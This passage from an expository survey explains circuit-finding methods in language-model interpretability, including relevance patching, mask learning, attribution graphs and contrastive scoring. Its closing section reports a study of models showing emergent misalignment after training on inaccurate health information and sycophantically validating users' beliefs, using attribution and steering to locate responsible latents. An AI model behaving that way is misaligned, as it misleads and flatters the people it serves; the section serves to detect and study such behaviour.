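Another problem is that gradients are noisy in deep models. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula for *sᵢ* but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. On the backward pass, relevance patching treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants, as attribution graphs do. It also holds constant the factor by which a neuron's nonlinear function scales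 its input.

Where the model multiplies two activations, RelP also halves the gradient so that their contributions add up to the product. For example, if the activations are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, which adds up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, using the logit difference as the score. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, and RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. This is an extreme case, but RelP did better across the eight models they tested. It still needs only one backward pass.

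RelP does not fix saturation. In the ReLU example, the input to the ReLU is 1 − 3 = −2 and its output is 0, so RelP holds the factor constant at 0 and again gives the part no credit. Like an attribution graph, RelP cannot explain why a head attends where it does.

### Neurons or SAE latents?

Better scoring has changed the case for building circuits from SAE latents rather than single neurons. Many researchers had assumed that single neurons were too entangled to form small circuits, and Marks and colleagues' comparison of latents with neurons seemed to confirm this.

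*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons represented neurons with the wrong numbers, the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. The paper instead uses the larger set of activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinear function. That function acts on each activation separately, which favors separate roles for them.

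One test case was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, scored by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. Each circuit was found using 300 pairs of prompts and tested on 40 others. Switching to the activations inside the layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still had a slight advantage over neurons with integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of the effect. RelP also became the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

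So an SAE is optional for a contrastive circuit. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But a small set of neurons isn't necessarily a readable circuit. When Arora and colleagues selected edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. Their main test also covers only one grammatical contrast in templated sentences, although results from two Gemma 2 models agree with it.

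### Learning the mask

Training a mask adjusts all its entries together, so each part's entry can depend on what else the circuit contains. Scoring each part separately leaves out this dependence.

In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, each entry can take any value from 0 to 1. The input to part *i* is then the sum, over all earlier parts *j*, of

*zⱼᵢyⱼ* + (1 − *zⱼᵢ*)*ỹⱼ*,

where *yⱼ* is the output of part *j* on the original prompt and *ỹⱼ* its output on the second one. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the mask. The loss is the KL divergence plus a penalty,

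λ₁(*t* − *s*) + λ₂(*t* − *s*)²,

where *s* is the share of edges removed so far and *t* is a target that rises during training. The method also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure towards the target. To fit a contrast, one would replace the KL divergence with the squared error in *D*. Bhaskar and colleagues use the logit difference only to evaluate the finished circuits.

At the end, each edge must be either in the circuit or out of it, so entries above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the others become 0. This rounding could ruin the fit if many entries were near 0.5. Edge Pruning therefore adds noise to the entries, stretches their range to between −0.1 and 1.1, and clips them to between 0 and 1, so that many end up at exactly 0 or 1.

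Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates. Every method removed about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | too slow | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits were worse than guessing. EAP has succeeded at recovering known circuits, but that success is measured by overlap with circuits that researchers found by hand. A method can do well on that measure and still find circuits that reproduce the model's output poorly. The comparison predates RelP and leaves out integrated gradients.

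Edge Pruning also works on larger models. For the task of deciding whether a Boolean expression is true, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B with 1,041 of its 3.9 million edges. The circuit's accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. The search took 32 high-end GPUs, partly because each part of the model needs its own mixture of inputs, so all earlier outputs have to stay in memory. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that a fast method such as EAP could narrow down the edges first.

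### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models that contain smaller circuits, rather than only improving the search for circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

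The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the prompts differ only in the opening mark. For each task, the researchers learned a mask over nodes, which are neurons, attention channels and the points where layers read from or write to the residual stream. Each node has a number between −1 and 1, and the mask keeps the node if that number is positive. This hard cutoff has no useful gradient, so the backward pass replaces it with a smooth curve.

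The training loss adds a charge for each node to the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. If we count only the two candidate tokens, the cross-entropy is

log(1 + *e*^(−*D*)),

where *D* is the logit difference. Fitting a two-choice task is therefore close to fitting a contrast score. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which on a single prompt would mean a *D* of about 1.8 and a probability of 86% for the right token. Unlike the squared error, this loss keeps falling as *D* grows. It favours circuits that do the task well over circuits that match the full model.

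At any given task loss, the circuits pruned from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average than those pruned from a dense model with the same loss on its training data. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One channel detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the second channel's value to the end of the string.

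The circuit can't work without the quote detector, even though the detector is the same for both answers. The detector acts as a gate, and an attribution that held attention fixed would leave it out. Fitting a mask can find it because each step runs the model with attention recomputed.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the ability of frontier models. The pruning is sensitive to its settings, and they ran up to 256 trials for each combination of model and task. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution, but that baseline wasn't RelP. There are also doubts about how faithful the circuits are.

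Gao and colleagues began applying the approach to existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

### Regression between latents

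SAE dictionaries can be so large that scoring the connections between latents takes a lot of compute even with gradient methods. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead record activations on many prompts and look for statistical relations between them. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses no interventions or gradients.

To explain a target, it predicts the target from the latents. With *D* as the target, which is an adaptation of their formula, we choose the weights *w* that minimise

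Σ(*D* − *w·f*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …),

where *f* is the list of latent activations on a prompt and the first sum runs over the prompts. The penalty on absolute values, known as the lasso, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. To link two layers, CircuitLasso predicts each later latent from the earlier ones in the same way. The order of the layers determines which way the edges point.

The method uses one forward pass per prompt and no backward pass. The compute for the regression on a single target grows linearly with the number of latents. Linking two layers scales quadratically, so doubling the size of both dictionaries quadruples the compute for the links.

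Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on heads and MLP layers in 16 synthetic cases with known circuits, and on the Mary and John task. They report that it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG in a fraction of the time. They left out RelP because, they say, it takes as long as EAP-IG. But Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and only one for RelP, so CircuitLasso's speed advantage is probably smaller over RelP than over EAP-IG.

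Regression is limited because it finds correlations. If the French prompts in a dataset happen to be about food, a food latent will help predict the French score minus the Spanish score, even if it has no effect on either score. A latent that is equally active on every prompt can't explain any variation in *D*, so the regression leaves it out even if the model depends on it. Yin and colleagues accept that their method maps dependencies rather than causal effects. They also note that learned masks, unlike their method, optimise faithfulness directly, and they leave a comparison of the two to future work. A sensible use of CircuitLasso would be to shortlist latents for testing by patching.

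### Fitting *D* or fitting both scores

With any of these methods except plain ranking, we could fit the circuit to reproduce the two scores separately instead of their difference, and the results can be very different. We can illustrate this with the three parts from the earlier example, where a shared part adds 8 to both scores, A adds 2 to *u* and B adds 1 to *v*, with ablated parts set to zero.

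| Parts kept | Score on *u* | Score on *v* | *D* | Squared error in *D* | Squared errors in *u* and *v*, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared part and A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 128 |
| Shared part | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

If the circuit can have only two parts, fitting *D* selects A and B, while fitting both scores selects the shared part and A, which makes the circuit's *D* twice the model's. If it can have only one part, fitting both scores selects the shared part, which contributes nothing to the difference.

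Some algebra shows why. If *eᵤ* and *eᵥ* are the circuit's errors on the two scores, then

*eᵤ*² + *eᵥ*² = ½(*eᵤ* − *eᵥ*)² + ½(*eᵤ* + *eᵥ*)².

The first term on the right is half the squared error in *D*. The second is the error that the two scores share, and fitting *D* alone removes it from the objective. If we fit both scores instead, the second term can dominate when the scores are large and their difference is small. Most of the circuit's parts then account for what the two directions have in common.

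Fitting *D* alone has the opposite weakness, because a circuit can match the gap between the two scores even when both are far from the model's own. At the output, a circuit could score "Mary" above "John" by the right amount while scoring hundreds of other words above both. The KL divergence penalises this because it compares the whole distribution.

A circuit from Arora and colleagues illustrates the choice of contrast. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and traced the sum of the five highest logits. They found a group of neurons that promotes capital cities in general. Across 50 such questions, turning down one neuron in this group usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Much of the group's effect would probably cancel in a circuit fitted to "Austin" minus "Sacramento", since the group should raise both logits, but it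 should be among the most important parts of a circuit fitted to "Austin" minus "Texas".

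## How can a circuit be traced back from a direction inside the model?

Most of the methods above produce a set of parts but don't show how those parts fit together. An attribution graph lets us start from a score and trace the contributions to it back to the words of the prompt. The score is usually a token's logit, but we can also use the score on a direction in the middle of the model.

### Building an attribution graph

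Ameisen and colleagues build the graph for a single prompt in five steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder.
2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors, the two gates discussed earlier.
3. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as a constant vector for each layer and token. These vectors are the error nodes.
4. Calculate how much each active latent, token embedding and error node contributes directly to each later latent and to the target.
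5. Prune most of the nodes and edges.

Step 3 is necessary because the transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers put their best transcoder into an 18-layer model without correcting for errors, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Adding the errors back and freezing the gates makes the outputs match the model's exactly on the prompt being studied, but the substitute may still compute them differently than the model does.

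Freezing the gates makes step 4 simple, because whatever a latent writes then travels to later layers through a fixed matrix *J*. If latent *s* has activation *aₛ* and writes the direction *dₛ*, and a later latent *t* reads the direction *eₜ*, the direct contribution of *s* to *t* is

*aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *Jeₜ*).

A latent that writes to several layers has one such term for each. In an invented example, a "Texas" latent has an activation of 4 at the word "Dallas". An attention head carries half of the latent's output to the last word, where the input to a "say Austin" latent rises by 0.6 for each unit that arrives. The contribution is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. All the contributions to a latent add up to its input, before the threshold for being active is applied. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one ends there.

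Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each input's share of a node's total input, using absolute values. They multiply the shares along each path from a node to the target, then add the products to get the node's influence. If a latent supplies 50% of the input to a second latent, which supplies 40% of the target's, that path adds 20% to the first latent's influence. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers chose these arbitrary thresholds to make the graph readable.

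As a check, they ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. When attention is frozen, direct contributions are almost certain to pass this test because the ablation repeats the arithmetic that produced them, so the check mainly tests the paths through several latents.

### A latent as the target

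Step 4 also works for targets other than logits. A logit is computed from the stored vector for its token, and any other vector can replace that one. For a feature direction *u*, the contribution of latent *s* is *aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *Ju*). The final step is slightly simpler than for a logit, because *u·h* is computed directly from the residual stream, while a logit is computed after one more normalisation.

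*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes this kind of substitution in a circuit of SAE latents. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M. One of its latents, in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit included nothing that feeds into this latent. Their method selects parts that affect the final logit difference, so it can miss parts that only explain how an intermediate latent arises.

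Mueller ran the same method with the latent's activation as the target, which revealed the latent's inputs. Latents in layer 0 detected particular numbers, those in layer 1 detected sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 detected increasing sequences. Another path began with latents for commas and narrowed to latents for commas inside lists of numbers. The circuit also included latents for numbered citations, probably because the dataset contained many of them.

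A circuit for an internal score can include parts that have no effect on the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but we wouldn't say that the boulder saved his life. Similarly, a latent can affect a direction score, and the score can affect the next token, without the latent changing the token.

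### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, used probe directions as targets in transcoder graphs, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models, with probes for four concepts:

| Concept | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences | Polite rewrites of the same sentences |
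| Sentiment | Favourable film reviews | Unfavourable film reviews |
| Reasoning | Questions that need several facts | Questions that need one fact |
| Truthfulness | True statements | False statements |

Each direction is the average activation over 5,000 positive examples minus the average over 5,000 negative ones, scaled to length 1. The activations come from the last token of each example.

The researchers trained a probe at every layer and traced from the layer where the average score of the positive examples rises most in a single step, provided the probe's accuracy there was close to the maximum. They didn't choose by accuracy alone because the residual stream carries information forward long after the model has computed it. In Gemma, the chosen layer was 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. This rule may be biased because a score can also rise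 when the whole activation gets larger. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the size of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Unless the scores are corrected for this growth, the steepest rise may come later than the layer where the concept forms.

Palit and colleagues built two graphs for each of 50 prompts per concept, one for the probe score and one for the next token. They then ablated the latents that were only in the probe graph, only in the token graph or in both. The table shows the average probe score in Gemma and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the top token changed.

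| Concept | No ablation | Probe graph only | Token graph only | Both graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 latents from the probe graph cut the score by 60% without changing any tokens. Removing about 350 latents from the token graph changed every token but barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate circuits to represent a concept and to produce its output.

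The last column weakens that conclusion. About 166 latents were in both toxicity graphs, and removing them lowered the score more than removing the 190 that were only in the probe graph. For truthfulness, the shared latents accounted for 93% of the score and the probe-only latents for 29%. Removing the probe-only latents also changed a quarter of the tokens. The reasoning result is hard to interpret because the score was negative on every test prompt, so the probe was detecting an absence of reasoning.

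The results in Llama are less consistent. Toxicity followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with the score falling from 0.43 to −0.10. For sentiment, removing the latents found only in the probe graph moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The score passed zero and ended up about five times as far from it, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a reduction in magnitude. For truthfulness, the ablation changed a score of 0.11 by only 0.001. There was hardly a representation to trace at the chosen layer, layer 1, where the probe was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the probe graph had just 11 latents of its own.

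Some of the separation may also come from the design of the experiment. Latents that act after the probe's layer can't affect the probe score, so removing any that are in the token graph would leave the score unchanged. This matters most when the probe is at an early layer. The latents in the probe's graph were selected for their contributions to the probe score, so removing them would be expected to change it. Palit and colleagues don't report ablating randomly chosen latents, so it's unclear how often removing any 350 active latents would change the next token. They also count only changes in the top token, so they could miss a large shift in probabilities.

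### What the probe graphs contain

Tracing a probe can show what it responds to, which may not be what its name suggests. Palit and colleagues expected the toxicity probe to isolate harmful intent, because the toxic sentences and their polite rewrites are about the same things. But most of the signal came from two first-layer latents, one that responds to insults about mental capacity and another that responds to expletives and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts, and either one shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. The polite rewrites remove the offensive words, so the probe could largely tell the two versions apart by detecting those words.

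The reasoning probe seems to have picked up a quirk of its dataset. One latent appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts but in none for simple recall prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", and some of the reasoning questions take that form. Similarly, one of the most informative latents for truthfulness responds to place names, and many of the false statements put a city in the wrong country.

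For sentiment, one prominent latent appeared in the graphs for 87 of 100 prompts and had almost the same activation on favourable and unfavourable reviews. It seems to detect that the text is a film review. It can appear because each graph accounts for the whole score on its prompt, including contributions that are the same on every prompt. Removing these constant contributions requires a second contrast, between prompts.

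Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the accuracy of the probe. They described each concept's graph at each layer with 35 measures, such as density and how concentrated the influence is. In Gemma, a regression on these measures predicted the accuracy of held-out probes with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer. When the researchers first subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the baseline rose to 0.59 and the graph measures reached 0.93. In Llama, the graph measures achieved only 0.34 on this second test, and the confidence interval included zero.

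### Orthogonal by construction

Palit and colleagues claim that the model represents the four concepts in orthogonal directions (at right angles to one another), but they measured this after Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its overlap with the ones before it. The largest cosine between any two of the resulting directions was 0.069, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical.

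Suppose *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. The component of *v* along *u* is 0.8*u*, and subtracting it from *v* leaves (0, 0.6), which is orthogonal to *u*. This correction would make almost any pair of directions orthogonal, so we can't infer how the model arranged them from a cosine near zero afterwards. We would need the cosines from before the correction.

The ablation results don't depend on this claim, because the paper's appendix states that the graphs use the original directions. For a contrastive circuit, though, the correction would change what *D* measures, because orthogonalising removes from *v* what it has in common with *u*, which the subtraction was meant to cancel. For example, a part that writes (3, 1) adds 3 to the score on *u* and 3 to the score on *v*, so it cancels. If we first orthogonalise *v* and scale it back to length 1, it becomes (0,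 1). The same part then adds only 1 to the second score, so it appears to add 2 to *D*.

### Tracing the difference between two answers

In two other studies, the target is a difference from the start, but a difference between answers. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, rank attention heads and MLP layers without gradients or patching. To compare "Paris" with "Rome", they

1. run each word through the model by itself and subtract the two final-layer activations, which gives a direction *r*;
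2. run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and subtract each part's outputs on the two prompts;
3. score each part by the dot product of its change in output with *r*, scaled to length 1.

The score thus contrasts both two answers and two prompts. Saurez and colleagues hypothesise that a part belongs to the circuit if and only if it responds differently to the two answer words. They also state that a part whose output is orthogonal to *r* is irrelevant to the task, but that can't be right for a head that only affects where a later head attends. Their own method accounts for such heads by estimating how much each part contributes to the queries, keys and values of later heads, and passing credit back through the layers.

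They compared circuits on four small models and three tasks, including the one about Mary and John. They measured the gap between each circuit's faithfulness and perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. For the Mary and John task on GPT-2 small, their method's gap was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. Their method did worse than EAP-IG in all 11 comparisons, though often by only a few hundredths. This may be partly because it considers only the last token and ignores normalisation. The direction between two answers therefore contains much of the information needed to find a circuit, but using gradients still produces a better one.

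The same scoring works with directions that don't come from answers. Saurez and colleagues added instructions such as "Answer with joy" to prompts, took the resulting change in activations as a direction and scored heads against it. They then steered 25 heads in Llama-3.2-1B towards each of five emotions. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the outputs, compared with 53.1% when they only gave the model the instruction. The results varied widely by emotion, with recognition rising from 49% to 88% for joy but falling from 55% to 24% for anger.

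Zhou and colleagues used a similar double contrast to find which latents make a model respond to "not". They measured how far each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model from "frog" towards "mammal" on a negated prompt, and subtracted the layer's push on the prompt without "not". They also compared the negated prompt with a second run on the same prompt, in which they stopped attention heads from moving information. The layers that scored highly in both comparisons were roughly between layers 17 and 25, and they split these layers' outputs into SAE latents.

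Some of these latents were easy to interpret. On a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, one promoted "metal" and "silver". On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, another promoted "Windows". But Zhou and colleagues examined about 50 latents on each of about 20 prompts, and found only 13 interpretable latents that promoted the answer, across 8 prompts. On the other prompts, either the latents made no sense or all the attribution went to the SAE's reconstruction error.

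This second kind of failure is a particular risk when the target is a difference. Suppose an MLP layer adds 5 to the score on *u* and 4 to the score on *v*, and the SAE reconstructs these as 4.5 and 4.2.

| | Score on *u* | Score on *v* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| SAE latents | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The SAE is off by 10% on *u* and 5% on *v*, but the error accounts for 70% of the difference. A dictionary that is good enough to explain either score may therefore be too inaccurate to explain *D*.

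Transcoder graphs have the same problem. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated and extended the graph method, report that in many cases error nodes are so prevalent that they block the important paths. They also found that transcoders can break up a smooth structure in the model's activations. Earlier research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but the graphs show latents that act like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of numbers. If some quantity varies smoothly along *u*, the graph may divide it among many such latents.

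### Rooting the graph at *u* − *v*

None of these studies roots a graph at the difference between the directions for two concepts. Palit and colleagues come close, because their probe directions are differences. Apart from scaling, their toxicity score is the score along the average toxic activation minus the score along the average polite one. Their toxicity graph therefore already explains a contrast score between two internal directions, although both directions belong to the same concept.

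They also compared graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, the two concepts they considered most closely related. The overlap (Jaccard index) was below 0.07 for every pair of layers. By the final layers, the two graphs for a prompt shared at most about 40 latents, while around 250 were only in the truthfulness graph and 460 only in the reasoning graph. This comparison lists which latents each graph contains, so it has the same weakness as subtracting one finished circuit from another.

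A graph for the difference itself would put *u* − *v* at the top. The following is a derivation from the formula for contributions, and we know of no experiment that tests it. Since the formula is linear in the target, the contribution of latent *s* to *D* is

*aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *J*(*u* − *v*)) = *aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *Ju*) − *aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *Jv*).

The subtraction rule applies here too, to embeddings and error nodes as well as latents. One backward pass from *u* − *v* gives all the contributions. The rule needs both directions at the same layer, so to contrast truthfulness with reasoning in Gemma, we would have to use layer 14, layer 15 or another layer for both. The contributions between latents don't depend on the target, so before pruning, the graphs for *u*, *v* and *D* differ only in the edges to the top node.

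A simple substitution can go wrong during pruning because the influence measure uses absolute values, so contributions that cancel along different paths still count. Suppose a word *X* activates latents A and B equally, A adds 4 to the score on *u*, B adds 4 to the score on *v*, and a third latent, C, adds 1 to the score on *u*. Then *D* = 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

| Node | Effect on *D* | Influence |
|---|---|---|
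| X, through A and B | 4 − 4 = 0 | 8/9 |
| A | 4 | 4/9 |
| B | −4 | 4/9 |
| C | 1 | 1/9 |

*X* has the most influence, although removing it would leave *D* unchanged. C, the only latent that separates the two scores, has the least, so a cutoff at 80% of the total influence removes it. The pruned graph then explains only what the scores share.

Keeping the signs when adding up the paths would give *X* a score of 0. A and B would still rank above C, even though they cancel like the two invitations in Lipton's example. A better method would build the full graph first and then choose nodes by how well they reproduce *D* together, using the objective for fitting a mask. In this example, C alone reproduces *D* = 1 exactly, so a small penalty on size is enough to keep it and drop the other three.

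## What do contrastive circuits show that ordinary circuits miss?

An ordinary circuit for a task includes many parts that the model also uses for other tasks, and a contrastive circuit should leave most of them out. We know of no study that fits both kinds of circuit to two directions in the middle of a model and compares the circuits. Several studies make related comparisons using different kinds of contrast.

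### The same parts for every task

Li and Subramani measured how much ordinary circuits overlap across examples of the same task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they attributed the log probability of the correct answer to the model's parts and kept the top 10% of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the task's circuit typically covered 89% of a single example's circuit with EAP-IG attribution and 78% with RelP.

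The models use much the same parts across tasks as well as across examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, made up of 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared parts are general-purpose.

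Some of the overlap follows from the sizes of the circuits and the model. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so the top 10% is 24 parts. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those 24 were MLP layers, and the model has only 26 of them. Any two sets of 24 layers out of 26 share at least 22, whatever the tasks. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for two tasks shared 83% and 88% of their combined parts, compared with 45% to 49% in the other three models.

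Smaller units are more specific to a task but vary between examples. In the task with Mary and John, 256 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B each appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. Setting all 256 to zero left the model's accuracy at 100%. But setting each example's own top latents to zero lowered the log probability of the correct name by at least 12, which divides the probability by more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example.

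The template latents did not all cancel, even though EAP-IG compared each prompt with one that had the same template and swapped names. A latent drops out completely only if its activation is identical on both prompts. The researchers then kept a fixed 10% of the remaining latents, however small their scores were.

The study covers models with up to 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. It measures the problem but doesn't test a remedy, since each circuit explains a single score. Li and Subramani ask whether an attribution method could account for specificity, and subtracting a second score is one way to try.

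### One experiment, two scores

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the subtraction. It examines how six open models match a verb to its subject in 29 languages. A typical prompt is "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which the model should complete with "speaks". In Spanish, the verb for "eat" is "como" after "yo" (I) and "comes" after "tú" (you).

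The researchers ran each prompt with a different pronoun, copied in one attention head's output from the original prompt, and measured the effect in two ways. Let *y* be the verb form for the original pronoun and *y*′ the form for the other one. If Δ is the change that the patch causes, then

ordinary score = Δ logit(*y*)

contrastive score = (Δ logit(*y*) − Δ logit(*y*′)) / *G*,

where *G* is the full gap in the logit difference between the two prompts. Dividing by *G* rescales every head by the same factor, so it doesn't affect a correlation. For the comparison below, the scores differ only in the subtraction.

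Gidi and colleagues scored every head in this way for each language, took absolute values, and correlated the scores between languages. Among the 24 languages that change the verb for person or number, the contrastive scores had an average correlation of 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the pair of pronouns and the direction of patching. Correlations between the ordinary scores were lower and varied more, so the same models seemed to share less between languages when the researchers looked only at the correct form.

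As an invented example, suppose restoring the original pronoun makes head A raise the logit of every Spanish verb form by 2, and head C raise the logit of every Finnish verb form by 2. In both languages, head B raises the correct form's logit by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. A ranks first in Spanish and C ranks first in Finnish if we rank heads by their effect on the correct form's logit. Subtracting the other form's logit cancels the effects of A and C and leaves only B, so the two languages look the same.

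English is informative because nearly all its verbs change in the present tense only in the third person singular. The contrastive score needs two different verb forms, so the researchers used the ordinary score here. In all six models, the pattern of important heads in English was closer to that of the conjugating languages when the contrast involved the third person singular. This suggests that the similarity depends on whether the model has to select a verb ending, not only on the language.

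The choice of score had little effect on what the shared heads appeared to do. The researchers compared how heads that ranked in the top 20 in both languages split their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt. The similarity was about 0.93 with either score. In conjugating languages, the top heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun under both scores, compared with 18% in languages that don't conjugate.

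The contrastive score gives a higher correlation, but the ordinary score is still the right one for studying how the correct form becomes likely at all. The contrastive score was also noisier when Gidi and colleagues followed the model BLOOM through its training. When they correlated the heads' ranks instead of their scores, the pattern was less clear, which suggests that a few strong heads account for much of the similarity.

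The study leaves out MLP layers, natural sentences and cases where the model gets the ending wrong. It patches one head at a time, so we don't know whether the top heads together would reproduce the choice of ending. Both scores use a second prompt, so the results show only what contrasting answers adds to contrasting prompts.

### The difference between two completions

When the behaviour of interest is a whole answer, there is no single competing token to subtract. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead took a model that sometimes behaves badly and compared two completions it gave to the same prompt, one with the bad behaviour and one without. Unlike OpenAI's earlier search for latents that changed during training, this method needs only one model.

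To score a latent with direction *d* at a token of the prompt, they used

δ = −(*g·d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*).

Here *a* is the activation at a middle layer, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the loss (the negative log probability of the completion). The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if we replaced the activation along *d* with its average, so a positive δ means the latent made the completion more likely. The researchers averaged δ over the tokens of the prompt, subtracted the good completion's result from the bad one's, and averaged the differences over many pairs.

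Suppose the activation along *d* is 4 on some prompt and 1 on average, and each extra unit lowers the loss of the bad completion by 0.2 and the loss of the good completion by 0.15. The activation is 3 above average, so the two attributions are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. Their difference is only 0.15, because this latent lowers both losses by similar amounts and most of its contribution cancels.

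Both completions follow the same prompt, so their activations on the prompt are the same and only the gradients differ. By the subtraction rule, the difference in attribution equals the attribution to a single contrast score, the log probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one. Because the researchers only used activations on the prompt, a latent that becomes active only after the model starts writing receives no attribution.

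They applied the method to two models:

| | Emergent misalignment | Undesirable validation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained to give inaccurate health information, then misbehaved more broadly | Sometimes endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't |
| Pairs of completions | 35 | 148 |
| Latents selected | Top 100 | Top 100 |
| Effect of the top latent when amplified | 53% increase in misalignment | 40% increase in undesirable validation |

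For comparison, they made a second list of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate, well-behaved one. They tested both lists by steering with each latent, suppressing it in the misbehaving model to see whether behaviour improved and amplifying it in the well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new completions. In both tests, more of the latents selected by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

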